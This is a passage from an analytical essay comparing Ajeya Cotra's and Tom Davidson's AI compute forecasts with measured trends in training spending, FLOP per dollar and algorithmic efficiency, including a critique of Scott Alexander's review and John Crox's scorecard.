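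Hadshar reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. Based on an Epoch AI estimate of current FLOP per dollar, she expected Cotra's 2022 figure to be more accurate than the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17. The two conclusions probably rest on different measures. An H100 bought for about $30,000 and run at its 16-bit peak for three years would provide about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's revised figure. Real training runs get much less because they use chips below their peak and have costs besides the chips. The superforecasters' median matches what a well-run H100 achieved, but they were forecasting a retail price, so the match is not strong evidence of accuracy.

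Prices fell somewhat faster than Cotra forecast. FLOP per dollar rose from about 10^17 in 2020 to at least 7 × 10^17 in 2025, doubling every 1.8 years or less rather than every 2.5 years as she had expected. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar doubling time, two years, for the 16-bit price-performance of data-centre GPUs.

Memory costs may slow this progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. If the cost of the other components per chip stayed the same, the cost of memory per chip would have risen by 57% and the total component cost by 30%. Part of the increase may be due to newer chips having more memory. A higher component cost doesn't raise the price of compute if the chip's speed rises by a larger percentage.

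### Crox's scorecard and Alexander's review

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used the comparison in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report.

Alexander found Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts "pretty close" on spending and FLOP per dollar, which he considered impressive. They had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, but the measured growth was 200%, a tripling. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Longer training runs, which neither model had included, also contributed to the gap.

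The comparison is less exact for Cotra than for Davidson because Cotra did not have a single growth rate. Crox's own figures were about 12-fold growth a year in effective compute, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Cotra's inputs imply that training compute grows 5.3-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year after that. Including 30% a year from algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 6.9-fold a year and then 2.4-fold. Her forecast up to 2025 was therefore much closer to the measured rate than Alexander's figure suggests.

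Alexander's favourable verdict on Cotra's spending forecast also applies mainly to those years. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive known training run grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Cotra expected spending to grow only 1.4-fold a year after 2025. If costs kept growing at the earlier rate, her spending forecast would fall behind by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.36 for algorithms. Cotra forecast the cost of a single run, whereas the data-centre boom that Alexander says she nearly predicted also includes spending on serving users and on research.

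Alexander writes that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, those numbers alone moved the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox got the rest of the change by reducing the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, having judged that AI systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That reduction alone would have moved the date to 2032. The result supports Alexander's view that algorithmic progress mattered, but not that correcting the growth rates is enough to reach 2030.

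The error in algorithmic progress was still by far the largest. Over five years, 30% annual improvement makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while threefold annual improvement makes them 243 times as efficient. The difference is a factor of 65, compared with about 2 each for spending and the price of compute.

Cotra's main source, the study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimise than an image classifier with a clear benchmark. But Astral Codex Ten cites later research suggesting that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the choice of AlexNet accounts for the rest.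 The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer to the outcome than hers, although they too were forecasting image classification.

The threefold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI measured the compute needed for training, while Gundlach and colleagues worked from the falling price of using models, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker support than three measurements of the same quantity would be.

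### Data, judgement and cancelling errors

Cotra's 2020 inputs put the largest training run of 2025 at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. The forecast was close largely because two errors offset each other. Spending was about half the $1 billion she forecast, and FLOP per dollar was about 2.5 times her forecast. Her 2022 revision removed this offset by raising FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18. With the same $1 billion of spending, the forecast would have been 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost eight times Grok 4's total.

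The spending forecast also started too low and grew too fast, and these errors partly offset each other. Cotra assumed that spending would start at about $1 million in 2020 and double every six months. GPT-3 had already cost $2–5 million, and spending from GPT-3 to Grok 4 actually doubled every eight or nine months.

The early measurements alone would not have produced a good spending forecast. If Cotra had followed OpenAI's trend, she would have forecast a training run costing about $50 billion in 2025, a hundred times Grok 4's cost. On prices, the 3.6-year doubling time from AI Impacts' first GPU study would have given about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, roughly a third of what an H100 achieved. She was right to expect faster progress, although one new chip was weak evidence for it.

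Her best judgement was about what companies could afford. She expected several to spend a few hundred million dollars on a single training run, and Grok 4's cost fell between her conservative forecast of $300 million and her main forecast of $1 billion. This argument did not depend on a growth trend, and it held up better than her forecasts for 2020 and 2021, in which she assumed that spending was already rising quickly.
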